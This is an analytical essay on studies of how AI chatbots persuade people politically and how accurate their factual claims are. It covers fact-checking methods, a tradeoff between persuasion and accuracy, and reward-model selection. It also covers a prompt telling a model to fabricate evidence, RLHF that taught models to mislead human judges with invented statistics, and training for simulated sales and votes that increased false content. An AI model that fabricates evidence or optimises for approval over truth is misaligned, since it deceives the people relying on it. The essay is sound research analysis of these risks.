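All 198 messages in the human test came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the third study, that version made only about three claims per conversation without the information prompt, and it was the most accurate of the four models tested. The test therefore can't show whether the checker rates the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 equally well. Those models made far more claims and received lower ratings, so obscure claims would distort their figures most. Having human fact-checkers rate a few hundred messages from these three models, especially ones written with the information prompt, would do more to answer this question than another test on the August 2024 version.

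#### A checker from the same family

A version of GPT-4o also checked claims that other versions of GPT-4o had made. Models from the same company may have learned the same false statistic in training, so one could state it and another could rate it as accurate. Searching the web reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the checker is also prompted to use its own knowledge.

This kind of error would make OpenAI's models look more accurate than Llama or Grok-3. It does not easily explain why newer OpenAI models scored lower than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, because the checker would have to share more factual errors with the August version than with the newer models. Re-rating a sample of the claims with another company's model would be an easy way to check for this error.

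### The same model with different scores

In the second study, 70 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate when it had one of the seven prompts other than the information prompt. In the third study, under the same conditions, 82 percent were. The gap is too big to be chance, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't explain it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o improved as well:

| Without the information prompt | Second study | Third study |
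|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5: share of claims accurate | 70.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.5: average rating | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4.5: claims per conversation | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024): share of claims accurate | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024): average rating | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024): claims per conversation | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The choice of topics is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy between the two studies, because both drew at random from the same 697 issues. Reward-model selection doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4.5's accuracy across all eight prompts still rose from 69.7 to 81.0 percent without that selection. Both models also made about as many claims as in the earlier study, so claim extraction seems to have worked in much the same way.

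That leaves the rating step as the most likely cause. The researchers ran their checks between 1 April and 18 May 2025. The second study ended on 10 April and the third began on 17 April, so they must have checked the third study's claims later than at least some of the second's. In the meantime, OpenAI may have changed the search-enabled model, or the search results may have changed. Either could have raised both models' scores without any change in their honesty or knowledge. The cut-off then magnified the effect, since a claim counts as inaccurate with a rating of 40 but accurate with a rating of 80. The average ratings rose by less than half as much as the share of claims counted as accurate.

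If the rating step did change, models can be compared reliably only within a single study. In the third study, which included both models, GPT-4.5 scored 82 percent and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 78 percent. Using GPT-4.5's 70 percent from the second study instead would reverse that order. The paper's statement that more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate comes from the second study. The equivalent figure in the third was 19 percent.

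### What a claim score leaves out

Even if the checker made no mistakes, the accuracy score would weight every claim equally. In the message about high-speed rail, the supposed effect on wages in Lille is the main reason to agree and the date of Japan's first line adds almost nothing, but each counts as one claim. A model that made nine true but trivial claims and invented the one statistic that changed someone's mind would score 90 percent.

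The score also doesn't account for what the model leaves out. Suppose the Lille study were real but ten similar studies of other cities had found no effect on wages. The model could cite only the Lille study and still receive a perfect rating for the claim. Someone who heard only about Lille would be more misled about the evidence than someone who heard about all eleven studies with one figure slightly wrong.

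A high claim accuracy score does not show that a model's conclusion is true. A model arguing that a safe vaccine is dangerous could score higher than one arguing correctly that it is safe. The first model could accurately report that some people fell ill after receiving the vaccine, without mentioning that just as many unvaccinated people fell ill, while the second could get the size and date of every trial wrong.

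## Which gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy

Three changes made models in the main study more persuasive but less accurate: the information prompt, reward-model selection on open models, and the move from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to the March 2025 version. But among open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy without clearly affecting persuasion.

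Hackenburg and colleagues write of a "potential tradeoff" between persuasiveness and accuracy. Beckwith, in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, a news release from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, omits "potential" and reports evidence of a "persuasion-accuracy tradeoff". That wording is fair if it means that persuasion rose and accuracy fell together in some of these experiments, but the data do not show that the two changes must occur together.

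### A pattern or a limit

"Tradeoff" can mean a pattern among tested systems, in which the changes that raised persuasion also lowered accuracy. It can also mean a limit beyond which no possible system can persuade more without getting more facts wrong. The pattern can exist without the limit. For example, the faster cars on sale in a given year may burn more fuel, but a better engine can still produce a car that is faster and burns less.

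The limit can be defined more exactly:

*P*(*a*) = the largest persuasive effect that any system could have while at least a share *a* of its claims is accurate

Let *P*(*a*) be the persuasiveness of the most persuasive system in which at least a share *a* of claims are accurate. *P*(*a*) can never rise as *a* rises, because any system that meets a 90 percent standard also meets an 80 percent standard. But it might stay flat if the most persuasive reply possible contains only true claims, since requiring accuracy would then not reduce persuasion. Accuracy limits persuasion only where *P*(*a*) falls, so that the most persuasive system at a 95 percent standard persuades less than the most persuasive system at a 70 percent standard.

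An experiment can only give a lower bound on *P*(*a*). If a chatbot whose claims are 80 percent accurate has an effect of 10 points, then *P*(80%) is at least 10, but another chatbot with the same accuracy might reach 14. Testing more chatbots can raise the lower bound but can't establish the maximum. The main study therefore can't establish a limit from its 19 models, none of which were trained for persuasion and accuracy together.

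### The changes side by side

The table shows how persuasion and accuracy moved with each change. Accuracy here is the share of claims with a rating above 50.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Information prompt, March 2025 GPT-4o | +2.29 (average of all models) | −16 (78% to 62%) |
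| Information prompt, GPT-4.5, second study | +2.29 (average of all models) | −14 (70% to 56%) |
| Information prompt, GPT-4.5, third study | +2.29 (average of all models) | −10 (82% to 72%) |
| Reward-model selection, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-3.5, second study | +2.97 | about −13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Ten times the computing power in first training, open models | +1.83 | higher |

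The information prompt provides the best evidence for the pattern, because the model stayed the same and its prompt was assigned at random. The two columns have different baselines, though. The gain of 2.29 points is over the plain prompt, while the accuracy figures compare the information prompt with the other seven prompts combined, so they can't show whether the second most persuasive prompt also lowered accuracy.

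The prompt increased persuasiveness more for GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version, and it also reduced their accuracy more. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but we would expect this result if the gain in persuasiveness and the loss of accuracy had a common cause, such as the large number of extra claims.

With the information prompt, a smaller share of the March version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, but it made more accurate claims in total. It made more than 25 claims per conversation with that prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Assuming round figures of 25 and 10, the number of accurate claims roughly doubled, from 7.8 to 15.5, and the number of inaccurate ones rose more than fourfold, from 2.2 to 9.5.

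The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to interpret. Participants got one or the other at random, so the March version really was more persuasive on these issues, and the checker rated its claims as less accurate. But OpenAI may have changed many things between August and March, and the changes that made the model more persuasive may be unrelated to those that made it less accurate. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 has the same problem to a greater degree, since they are different models.

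Reward-model selection changed only which of several candidate replies the person saw, and it lowered accuracy only slightly. The open models lost about one percentage point of accuracy for each point of persuasion they gained. Between the two versions of GPT-4o, the loss was about 3.6 percentage points for each point gained. The ratio of accuracy lost to persuasion gained therefore varied even among the changes that fit the pattern, and someone choosing between methods could get a similar gain in persuasion with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

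Hackenburg and colleagues measured personalization's effect on opinions but not on accuracy. Personalization added only 0.43 points of persuasion, so even a clear effect on accuracy would hardly have changed the overall findings.

### Changes that broke the pattern

The open models with identical post-training are the clearest exception. In the first study, the persuasive effect rose from 1.2 points for the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, to 8.7 points for the largest, a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama. Accuracy also rose with scale, so persuasion and accuracy can improve together over this range. But even the most persuasive of these models had a smaller effect than GPT-4.5, so the two might still stop improving together in the strongest persuaders.

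Larger models are generally more accurate, but this did not hold reliably among the developers' own models. In the second study, GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than GPT-3.5's, even though GPT-4.5 came out more than two years later and, by outside estimates, used about 80 times as much computing power in pretraining. GPT-4.5 was also about three points more persuasive, so the comparison fits the pattern of greater persuasiveness coming with lower accuracy.

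Three of the four models in the third study fit the pattern neatly:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, and without the information prompt 78 percent of its claims were accurate.
- GPT-4.5 had an effect of 10.5 points, with 82 percent accurate.
- The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 points, with 89.5 percent accurate.

Grok-3 was an exception because its lower accuracy brought no clear gain in persuasion. Its accuracy was closer to that of much smaller models, but its effect was only 9.1 points, too close to that of the August version of GPT-4o to tell them apart.

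Some comparisons in the second study are also evidence against a tight link between persuasiveness and accuracy. GPT-4.5 and the smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, were about equally accurate, with roughly 70 percent of claims above the cut-off, but GPT-4.5's persuasive effect was 11.4 points and the smaller Llama's was 5.9. With reward-model selection, the same Llama became at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, which was considerably more accurate. If another system can be just as persuasive and more accurate, the less accurate system has not reached a universal limit on combining the two. Such a limit therefore cannot explain why the Llama models lost accuracy when reward-model selection made them more persuasive.

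Supervised fine-tuning points the same way. On its own it raised the open models' accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and left persuasion about where it was. (Many of the conversations it imitated came from GPT-4o, which may be why the Llama models' claims became more accurate.) The researchers also tested it together with reward-model selection. If the two methods' effects simply add up, the combination compares with the untrained models as follows:

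- persuasive effect: 0.26 + 2.32 = +2.58 points
- share of claims accurate: 4.89 − 2.22 = +2.67 percentage points

By that calculation, combining the two training methods produced models that were both more persuasive and more accurate than the untrained ones. The calculation assumes that the effects of the two methods add up. The researchers tested this for persuasion and found no evidence against it, but it remains an assumption for accuracy. Comparing the combined models directly with the untrained ones would settle the question. If the effects do add up, the abstract's statement that methods which increased persuasiveness also "systematically decreased factual accuracy" is true of reward-model selection alone but not of the combination.

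### The most persuasive conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations they had already collected to estimate how persuasive a campaign would be if it combined the best model, prompt and training method to change as many minds as possible. They couldn't use the highest average effect of any combination as their estimate. With so many combinations, chance probably raised the highest average, for example through an unusual number of people who were easy to persuade, so it would overstate the effect that combination would have if tried again.

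They used a technique called cross-fitting to avoid this:

1. They divided the conversations into parts.
2. Leaving out one part at a time, they trained a random forest (a statistical model that averages many decision trees) on the rest. It learned to predict opinion change from the study, language model, prompt, training method and use of personal details.
3. They used it to predict the effects in the part they had left out, so no conversation's outcome influenced its own prediction.
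4. They picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured their actual effect against the control group.

The procedure left out the first round of conversations, which covered different issues. The 500 conversations may come from several combinations, so the estimate applies to a group of very persuasive set-ups, not to a single chatbot that the researchers built for the purpose. It is also less precise than the study's overall averages. If individual results scatter by about 20 points around what people's earlier opinions would predict, the margin of error for 500 conversations is nearly two points either way.

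| | Average conversation | 500 predicted to be most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Inaccurate claims (calculated) | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Accurate claims (calculated) | 4.7 | 15.8 |

The last two rows come from multiplying the number of claims by the shares. For the most persuasive conversations, 22.5 × 0.30 gives 6.75 inaccurate claims, which leaves 15.75 accurate ones. People in these conversations heard about 5.9 more inaccurate claims than people in an average conversation and moved 6.5 points further. Each extra point of persuasion came with about 0.9 more inaccurate claims and about 1.7 more accurate ones. About 35 percent of the roughly 17 extra claims were inaccurate, more than twice the rate in the average conversation.

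The figure of 0.9 is a difference between two groups of conversations. The groups also differ in model, prompt, training and the number of true claims, so the figure doesn't mean that adding one false claim to a conversation would move someone by about a point.

#### Why the counts are approximate

Multiplying the average number of claims by the average error rate gives the correct average number of inaccurate claims per conversation only if conversations with many claims have the same error rate as conversations with few. In a hypothetical pair of conversations, one contains 40 claims, 40 percent of them inaccurate, and the other contains 5 claims, 20 percent of them inaccurate. They average 22.5 claims and a 30 percent error rate, the same as the 500 conversations, so multiplying the averages gives 6.75 inaccurate claims per conversation. But the two conversations actually contain 16 and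 1 inaccurate claims, an average of 8.5. If the error rates were swapped, the average would be 5.

In general:

average number of inaccurate claims = average claims × average error rate + covariance

The covariance measures how far the number of claims and the error rate rise together across conversations. In the main study they often did, so 6.8 is more likely to be too low than too high. (If the 30 percent is a share of all claims pooled together, and not an average over conversations, the multiplication is exact.)

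As a rough check, Hackenburg and colleagues' overall figures imply about 89,000 inaccurate claims in about 91,000 conversations, or just under one per conversation. That is close to the calculated 0.9, even though the overall figures include the first round. No similar total is available to check the 500.

### Tests on newer models

All these results come from models that are now at least a year and a half old. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the same information prompt on a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK talked with it for two to six rounds about one of 60 issues from the main study. The experiment mainly tested whether it helps to warn people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them, but every conversation also went through the main study's checking procedure, with the same prompts,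 checking model and cut-off.

GPT-5.6 Terra made 12,681 claims, and 95.7 percent of them counted as accurate, compared with 62 percent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o with the same prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged about 8.5 claims per conversation, of which about 0.4 were inaccurate. In three quarters of the conversations that contained claims, every claim was accurate. More than half of the model's inaccurate claims were rated exactly 50, which was the cut-off.

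The checks took place more than a year apart, so the web had changed and the checking model may have changed too. A change of this kind probably raised GPT-4.5's accuracy score with the information prompt by 16 points between the main study's second and third studies. The rise here is 34 points, so a more lenient checker is unlikely to explain all of it. The choice of issues may also have contributed, since accuracy ranged from 83.5 to 99.3 percent across the 60 issues here and the main study covered many others.

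Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may give people more information without losing as much accuracy. They point out that GPT-5.6 Terra made 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the main study's average of 0.70. But that average includes very small models and prompts that didn't ask for facts. If conversations with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o lasted the usual seven turns, it made about 3.6 claims per message with the information prompt, many more than GPT-5.6 Terra.

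With the other prompts, the same version of GPT-4o made at most about 1.4 claims per message, and 78 percent of them were accurate. GPT-5.6 Terra was therefore much more accurate than GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o made fewer claims. A persuasive chatbot can evidently make two claims per message and get nearly all of them right, but the experiment can't show whether accuracy would stay that high at three or four.

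It is also unclear how persuasive GPT-5.6 Terra was by the main study's standard. Among people who saw no warning or label, agreement rose by 12.6 points from before the conversation to after it, but there was no comparison group without a persuasive conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had also chosen issues on which the earlier models did well, with effects between 10.1 and 21.3 points, so 12.6 points is not obviously an improvement.

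This may not be a real decline, because the conversations were shorter than in the main study, and issues picked for their strong results tend to include some whose first results were high by chance. Still, the newer model may have become more accurate but somewhat less persuasive. The result makes it hard to believe that an effect of around ten points requires a fifth or more of a model's claims to be wrong, but it leaves open whether an effect of 16 points does.

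The experiment also does not show whether the information prompt still reduces accuracy, because every participant's chatbot had that prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra might get 99 percent of its claims right with a plain prompt, in which case the information prompt would still be reducing accuracy, though with far fewer errors than before.

In the opinion experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, every AI system also had the information prompt, so there was no AI system without it for comparison. These systems made far more claims than even the most persuasive conversations in the main study contained, yet some of them were more accurate than the human persuaders. AI was more persuasive than the humans overall, and if that was also true of these more accurate systems, they beat the humans on both persuasion and accuracy.

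*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found no overall persuasive advantage for an information prompt over a plain one across seven models and two issues. Calls to action were associated with larger changes of opinion, but explicit sources and numbers were not. If the information prompt's lack of advantage holds more widely, any accuracy lost by using it comes with no gain in persuasion, so there is no tradeoff.

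The result covers only two issues, compared with 707 in the main study, and may reflect what people already knew about those two. Newer models may also supply many facts without being told to, in which case the information prompt would add little. Comparing the number and accuracy of claims under both prompts in a current model would help show whether this explains the result and whether the prompt still lowers accuracy. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison as of early October 2026.

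## Whether false claims do the persuading, and why they increase

The 500 most persuasive conversations in the main study contained nearly seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in the average conversation. The extra false claims may have made these conversations more persuasive, or they may be a byproduct of making more claims, since a model that makes 22 claims has more chances to be wrong than one that makes five. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the falls in accuracy they found fit both explanations equally well. They also ran two tests to tell them apart. Both results lean towards the second explanation, but the first test provides little evidence.

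### What each account predicts

Suppose that each accurate claim in a conversation moves opinion by *t* points on average, and each inaccurate claim by *f* points. Leaving aside everything else that persuades people:

persuasive effect = *t* × accurate claims + *f* × inaccurate claims

If false claims cause the extra persuasion, *f* is larger than *t*. This is plausible because a speaker who invents a study can make it exactly on topic and its result as large as they like, while a truthful speaker is limited to the evidence that exists. If so, replacing true claims with false ones should make a conversation more persuasive.

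If false claims are a byproduct, *f* is no larger than *t*. The two might be equal, because a person who can't tell a real statistic from an invented one will respond to both the same way. False claims would then still persuade people, but no better than true ones. *f* might instead be smaller if false claims more often sound implausible or contradict something the person knows.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to make a persuasive chatbot more accurate. If *t* and *f* are both 0.30 points, deleting the 6.8 inaccurate claims from one of the 500 conversations would reduce its 15.9-point effect by about 2 points, and replacing them with true claims would leave the effect unchanged. If *f* is larger than *t*, even replacing them would make the chatbot less persuasive.

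### An instruction to make things up

In the second study, the researchers told the largest Llama model to act as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. They compared 1,840 conversations under this prompt to conversations in which the same model had the ordinary information prompt.

The share of accurate claims fell by 2.51 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.72 to 4.29). The persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points (interval from a fall of 1.74 to a rise of 0.28), which could easily be due to chance (p = .157). If false claims were especially persuasive, the effect should have risen.

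But the prompt hardly changed how accurate the model's claims were. About 73 percent counted as accurate, compared with about 75 percent under the information prompt. The instruction allowed the model to fabricate evidence but didn't require it, and about a quarter of the model's claims were already inaccurate without that instruction.

A rough calculation shows how little the test can rule out. Conversations with the information prompt averaged about nine claims in the second study. If the Llama model made that many with both prompts, a drop of 2.51 percentage points is only 0.23 extra false claims per conversation, or one in every four or five conversations. The difference between a false claim and a true one is then:

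*f* − *t* = change in persuasive effect / 0.23

At the top of the interval, this gives 0.28 / 0.23, or about 1.2 points. The result is therefore compatible with a false claim being worth much less than a true one, or 1.2 points more, which is four times the 0.30 points the researchers estimated for an average claim.

The comparison may also have slightly understated the fabrication prompt's effect. The sample sizes in the supplement suggest that about 400 of the roughly 1,770 people in the comparison group talked to a Llama model with reward-model selection, which the fabrication group apparently did not have. Selection added 2.32 points on the open models, so it could have raised the comparison group's average by about half a point. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, the real difference may be closer to −0.2 than to −0.73.

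A stronger test would keep the number and topics of the claims fixed and swap a few true ones for false ones at random. If each false claim added 0.30 points more than a true one, swapping four would increase the effect by 1.2 points. Based on the precision of the fabrication test, an experiment with about 2,500 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The researchers would have to deceive participants deliberately and correct the falsehoods afterwards.

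### Inaccurate claims against total claims

For their second test, Hackenburg and colleagues took every combination of model, prompt and training method and fitted this equation to the averages:

opinion change = *a* + *t* × total claims + (*f* − *t*) × inaccurate claims

This is the earlier equation rearranged, because the number of accurate claims is the total minus the inaccurate ones. With the total fixed, one more inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim, so the last coefficient is the difference between their coefficients in the earlier equation. The final column below adds the two coefficients from the rearranged equation to get *f*.

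| Round of conversations | *t* | *f* − *t* (95 percent interval) | Implied *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, first conversation | 1.21 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) | −2.24 |
| First study, second conversation | 0.43 | −0.20 (−4.07 to +3.66) | 0.23 |
| Second study | 0.49 | −0.35 (−0.89 to +0.18) | 0.14 |
| Third study | 0.31 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) | 0.01 |

Inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion than accurate ones in any round. In the third study, an inaccurate claim was associated with almost no persuasion, which, taken literally, would mean that the accurate claims did nearly all of the persuading.

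These figures should not be taken literally. If they were, the first row would mean that every false claim moved people more than two points in the wrong direction. That round included very small models such as Qwen1.5-0.5B, which got most of its claims wrong and persuaded hardly anyone. A model that weak probably argues badly in every way, so its count of false claims is partly a measure of its general weakness.

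Something similar may have happened in the third study. The supplement gives the number of claims, their accuracy and the persuasive effect for each model with the information prompt. Multiplying the averages, as before, gives approximate numbers of accurate and inaccurate claims:

| Information prompt, third study | Claims | Accurate | Inaccurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.9 | 9.2 | 1.7 | 10.4 |
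| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 27.8 | 17.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 15.8 | 19.4 | 11.8 |

The March version of GPT-4o made about four more inaccurate claims per conversation than GPT-4.5 and was no more persuasive. Grok-3 made about as many accurate claims as GPT-4.5 and three times as many inaccurate ones, yet its persuasive effect was almost four points smaller than GPT-4.5's. Across the four models, persuasiveness correlates much more closely with the number of accurate claims than with the number of inaccurate ones.

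Grok-3 may be less persuasive for other reasons, though. People may tire of a chatbot that makes 35 claims. The equation also gives the thirtieth claim the same weight as the third. If later claims persuade less, the conversations with the most claims will be less persuasive than the equation predicts. Those conversations also tend to have the most false claims, so falsehood would wrongly appear to be the cause.

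The byproduct account is still more likely to be right. Models that made many more false claims did not persuade more people, and neither test produced evidence against the account. But the evidence is too indirect to show that a false claim is less persuasive than a true one, or that the two are equally persuasive.

### Running out of reliable facts

If false claims are a byproduct of making many claims, their number should rise, but it is less obvious why their share would rise too. A model that always got 22 percent of its claims wrong would make 2.2 false claims in 10 and 5.5 in 25, and its accuracy would stay at 78 percent. But the accuracy of the March version of GPT-4o fell from 78 percent to 62 percent with the information prompt.

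One possible reason is that a model uses its best-supported facts first and then has to use less reliable ones. By the earlier round figures, the March version made 7.8 accurate claims out of 10 with other prompts and 15.5 out of 25 with the information prompt. So 7.7 of the 15 added claims, or about 51 percent, were accurate.

If the first ten claims were as good as before, the added ones were right only about half the time. The same calculation with the supplement's exact figures gives:

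| Model, third study | Accuracy without the information prompt | Claims added by the prompt | Accuracy of the added claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90% | 7.9 | 82% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 14.0 | 66% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 18.4 | 54% |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 22.2 | 28% |

The more claims a model added, the less accurate the added claims were. We would expect this if models were running out of reliable facts, but with only four models, the pattern could reflect other differences between them.

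There are far more than 25 true facts about housing or immigration, so a model must be running out of the facts that it can produce reliably. Newer models seem to have more of these. GPT-5.6 Terra made about 8.5 claims per conversation with nearly 96 percent accuracy. The AI systems that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested averaged about 37 claims, and some of the systems were more accurate than the human persuaders.

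The calculation assumes that the information prompt left the first ten claims unchanged, which may be wrong. The prompt asks for data points, research findings and specific studies, and specific claims are easier to get wrong. "Faster trains attract more passengers" is a safe claim, but "A 2017 study of 38 stations in Spain found that passenger numbers rose by 23 percent" could be wrong about the year, the number of stations, the country or the result. If a model got each of those four details right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole claim would be right only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). The prompt could therefore make even a model's first claim less accurate.

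One false claim may also lead to others. If a model cites a study that doesn't exist and the person asks about it, the model may describe the study's methods and results, and each of those statements would count as another false claim.

The position of errors in a conversation would help separate these explanations. If the model is running out of facts, its early claims should be as accurate as usual and its later ones less accurate. If specific claims are the problem, accuracy should be lower from the first message. If one error leads to another, false claims should come in runs about the same study or event. Hackenburg and colleagues have a rating for every claim, so they could check this, but they do not report accuracy by position.

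### Choosing replies without checking them

Selecting replies with a reward model lowered accuracy even though the prompt stayed the same. The reward model chose replies by their expected effect on opinion. It was also trained to predict whether the person would give the reply a thumbs-up, what they would write next, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and feeling understood. None of these targets depended on whether a reply was true.

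To see how this could favour a false reply, take an invented town that has lowered its speed limit to 20 miles per hour. Injuries on its roads fell from 50 to 46 a year. A model arguing for lower limits elsewhere writes four candidates:

| Candidate reply | Accurate? | Predicted change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the town fell from 50 to 46 a year. | Yes | 5.8 |
| Injuries in the town fell by half in a year. | No | 7.1 |
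| Children should be able to walk to school safely. | Nothing to check | 6.0 |
| Journeys in the town took only a minute longer. | Yes | 3.9 |

The system sends the second reply because halving injuries is more impressive than cutting them by 8 percent. If injuries really had fallen by half, the reply it sent would have been accurate. Selection therefore favours false claims only if false candidates tend to score higher than true ones.

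Even a slight tendency for candidates with false claims to score higher is enough to lower accuracy by about as much as the researchers found. Suppose that three of every 12 candidates contain a false claim. If false and accurate candidates score equally well on average, the winner will be false 25 percent of the time. If the false candidates score a tenth of a standard deviation higher, the winner will be false about 28 percent of the time. This increase of about 3 percentage points is slightly larger than the 2.22-point drop in accuracy that the researchers found in the open models.

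The extra claims could explain the drop in accuracy just as well. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation on these models. If they otherwise made five claims with 75 percent accuracy, and the added claims were 63 percent accurate, overall accuracy would also fall by 2.2 percentage points. Restricting the reward model to candidates with the same number of claims would show whether it selects for false claims.

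Supervised fine-tuning didn't select for truth either, since the researchers chose its examples by how much people's opinions had changed. Yet it made the Llama models more accurate, so training that doesn't select for truth can raise or lower accuracy, depending on what the model learns from.

### Training for approval, sales and votes

None of this explains why the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate than the August 2024 version even without the information prompt. One possible reason is that developers train models to please users, who can't easily tell when a model is wrong.

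Participants' ratings in the main study fit the second half of that suspicion. With the information prompt, people rated how much they had learned at 80 out of 100 after talking with the March version and 72 after talking with the August version. Yet 62 percent of the March version's claims were accurate, compared with 84 percent of the August version's. Grok-3 was rated 75, although fewer than half of its claims were accurate. Training on ratings like these would have rewarded the less accurate models.

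In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a reward model to imitate them, and then train the original model to score well with the reward model. The researchers trained two models with seven billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

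| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests like those people use | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely did. The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. In one example, it invented statistics, and the person judging the answer cited them as a reason for agreeing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem was what the researchers had rewarded, not reinforcement learning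 itself.

The models in this experiment were small even for 2024, and the readers had little time. Errors became more convincing but not more common, so the experiment can't explain why accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points between two versions of GPT-4o. It does count against the strongest reading of the main study's regression, that false claims have no persuasive value, since people plainly can be persuaded by a well-made invented statistic.

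#### Simulated customers and voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, examined whether training a model to win over an audience makes false content more common. They used two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about eight billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people with different personalities, simulated by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the version most of them chose. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

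GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for content that the source material did not support. The results for the second version of the training were:

| Task | Model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | False content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
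| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, but the abstract gives relative increases, which sound larger. For example, a rise from 2.3 to 2.6 percent of sales pitches becomes "a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing". The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in vote share with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation from a different model, Qwen.

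Two results are exceptions to a simple tradeoff between persuasiveness and accuracy. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less often false, so training for popularity does not have to increase falsehood. Qwen's sales pitches contained more false content after training but sales barely rose, which suggests that some of the false content was not persuasive.

The check tests whether each message matches its source, not whether it is true. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, which counts as misrepresentation even if the case is silicone. El and Zou tested only one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). The gains in votes and engagement come only from simulated audiences, which may respond to exaggeration differently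 from people.

The first version of the training closely resembles the main study's supervised fine-tuning, since both teach a model to imitate successful messages. But the first version increased false content in five of El and Zou's six cases, while the main study's fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate. This may be because El and Zou's models learned from their own winning messages, including any errors that had helped them win, while the Llama models learned partly from a more accurate model.

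#### Training in stages

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of three kinds of training on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests to be persuasive, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed people's opinions more than the other. In the experiment, 835 adults in the United States read texts on ten political issues from one of the three resulting versions, GPT-4, or a neutral source.

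Training on persuasive arguments increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained version. The final stage added 0.03, which could be due to chance. GPT-4's texts had no detectable effect compared with the neutral ones, although AI-written messages moved opinion by six or seven points in the main study. The experiment had only about 167 people in each group, so it may have missed modest effects.

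The gain in persuasiveness came from training on persuasive arguments after the model had already learned from conspiracy material, so exposure to false content alone did not make the model as persuasive as it could be. But Dalmiere and colleagues measured success by the change in people's attitudes, which can't show whether the more persuasive version also made more false claims. Fact-checking the texts from each stage with the main study's procedure would show whether accuracy fell when persuasion rose or had already fallen during the conspiracy training.

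## Instructing models to be accurate, and misleading with true statements

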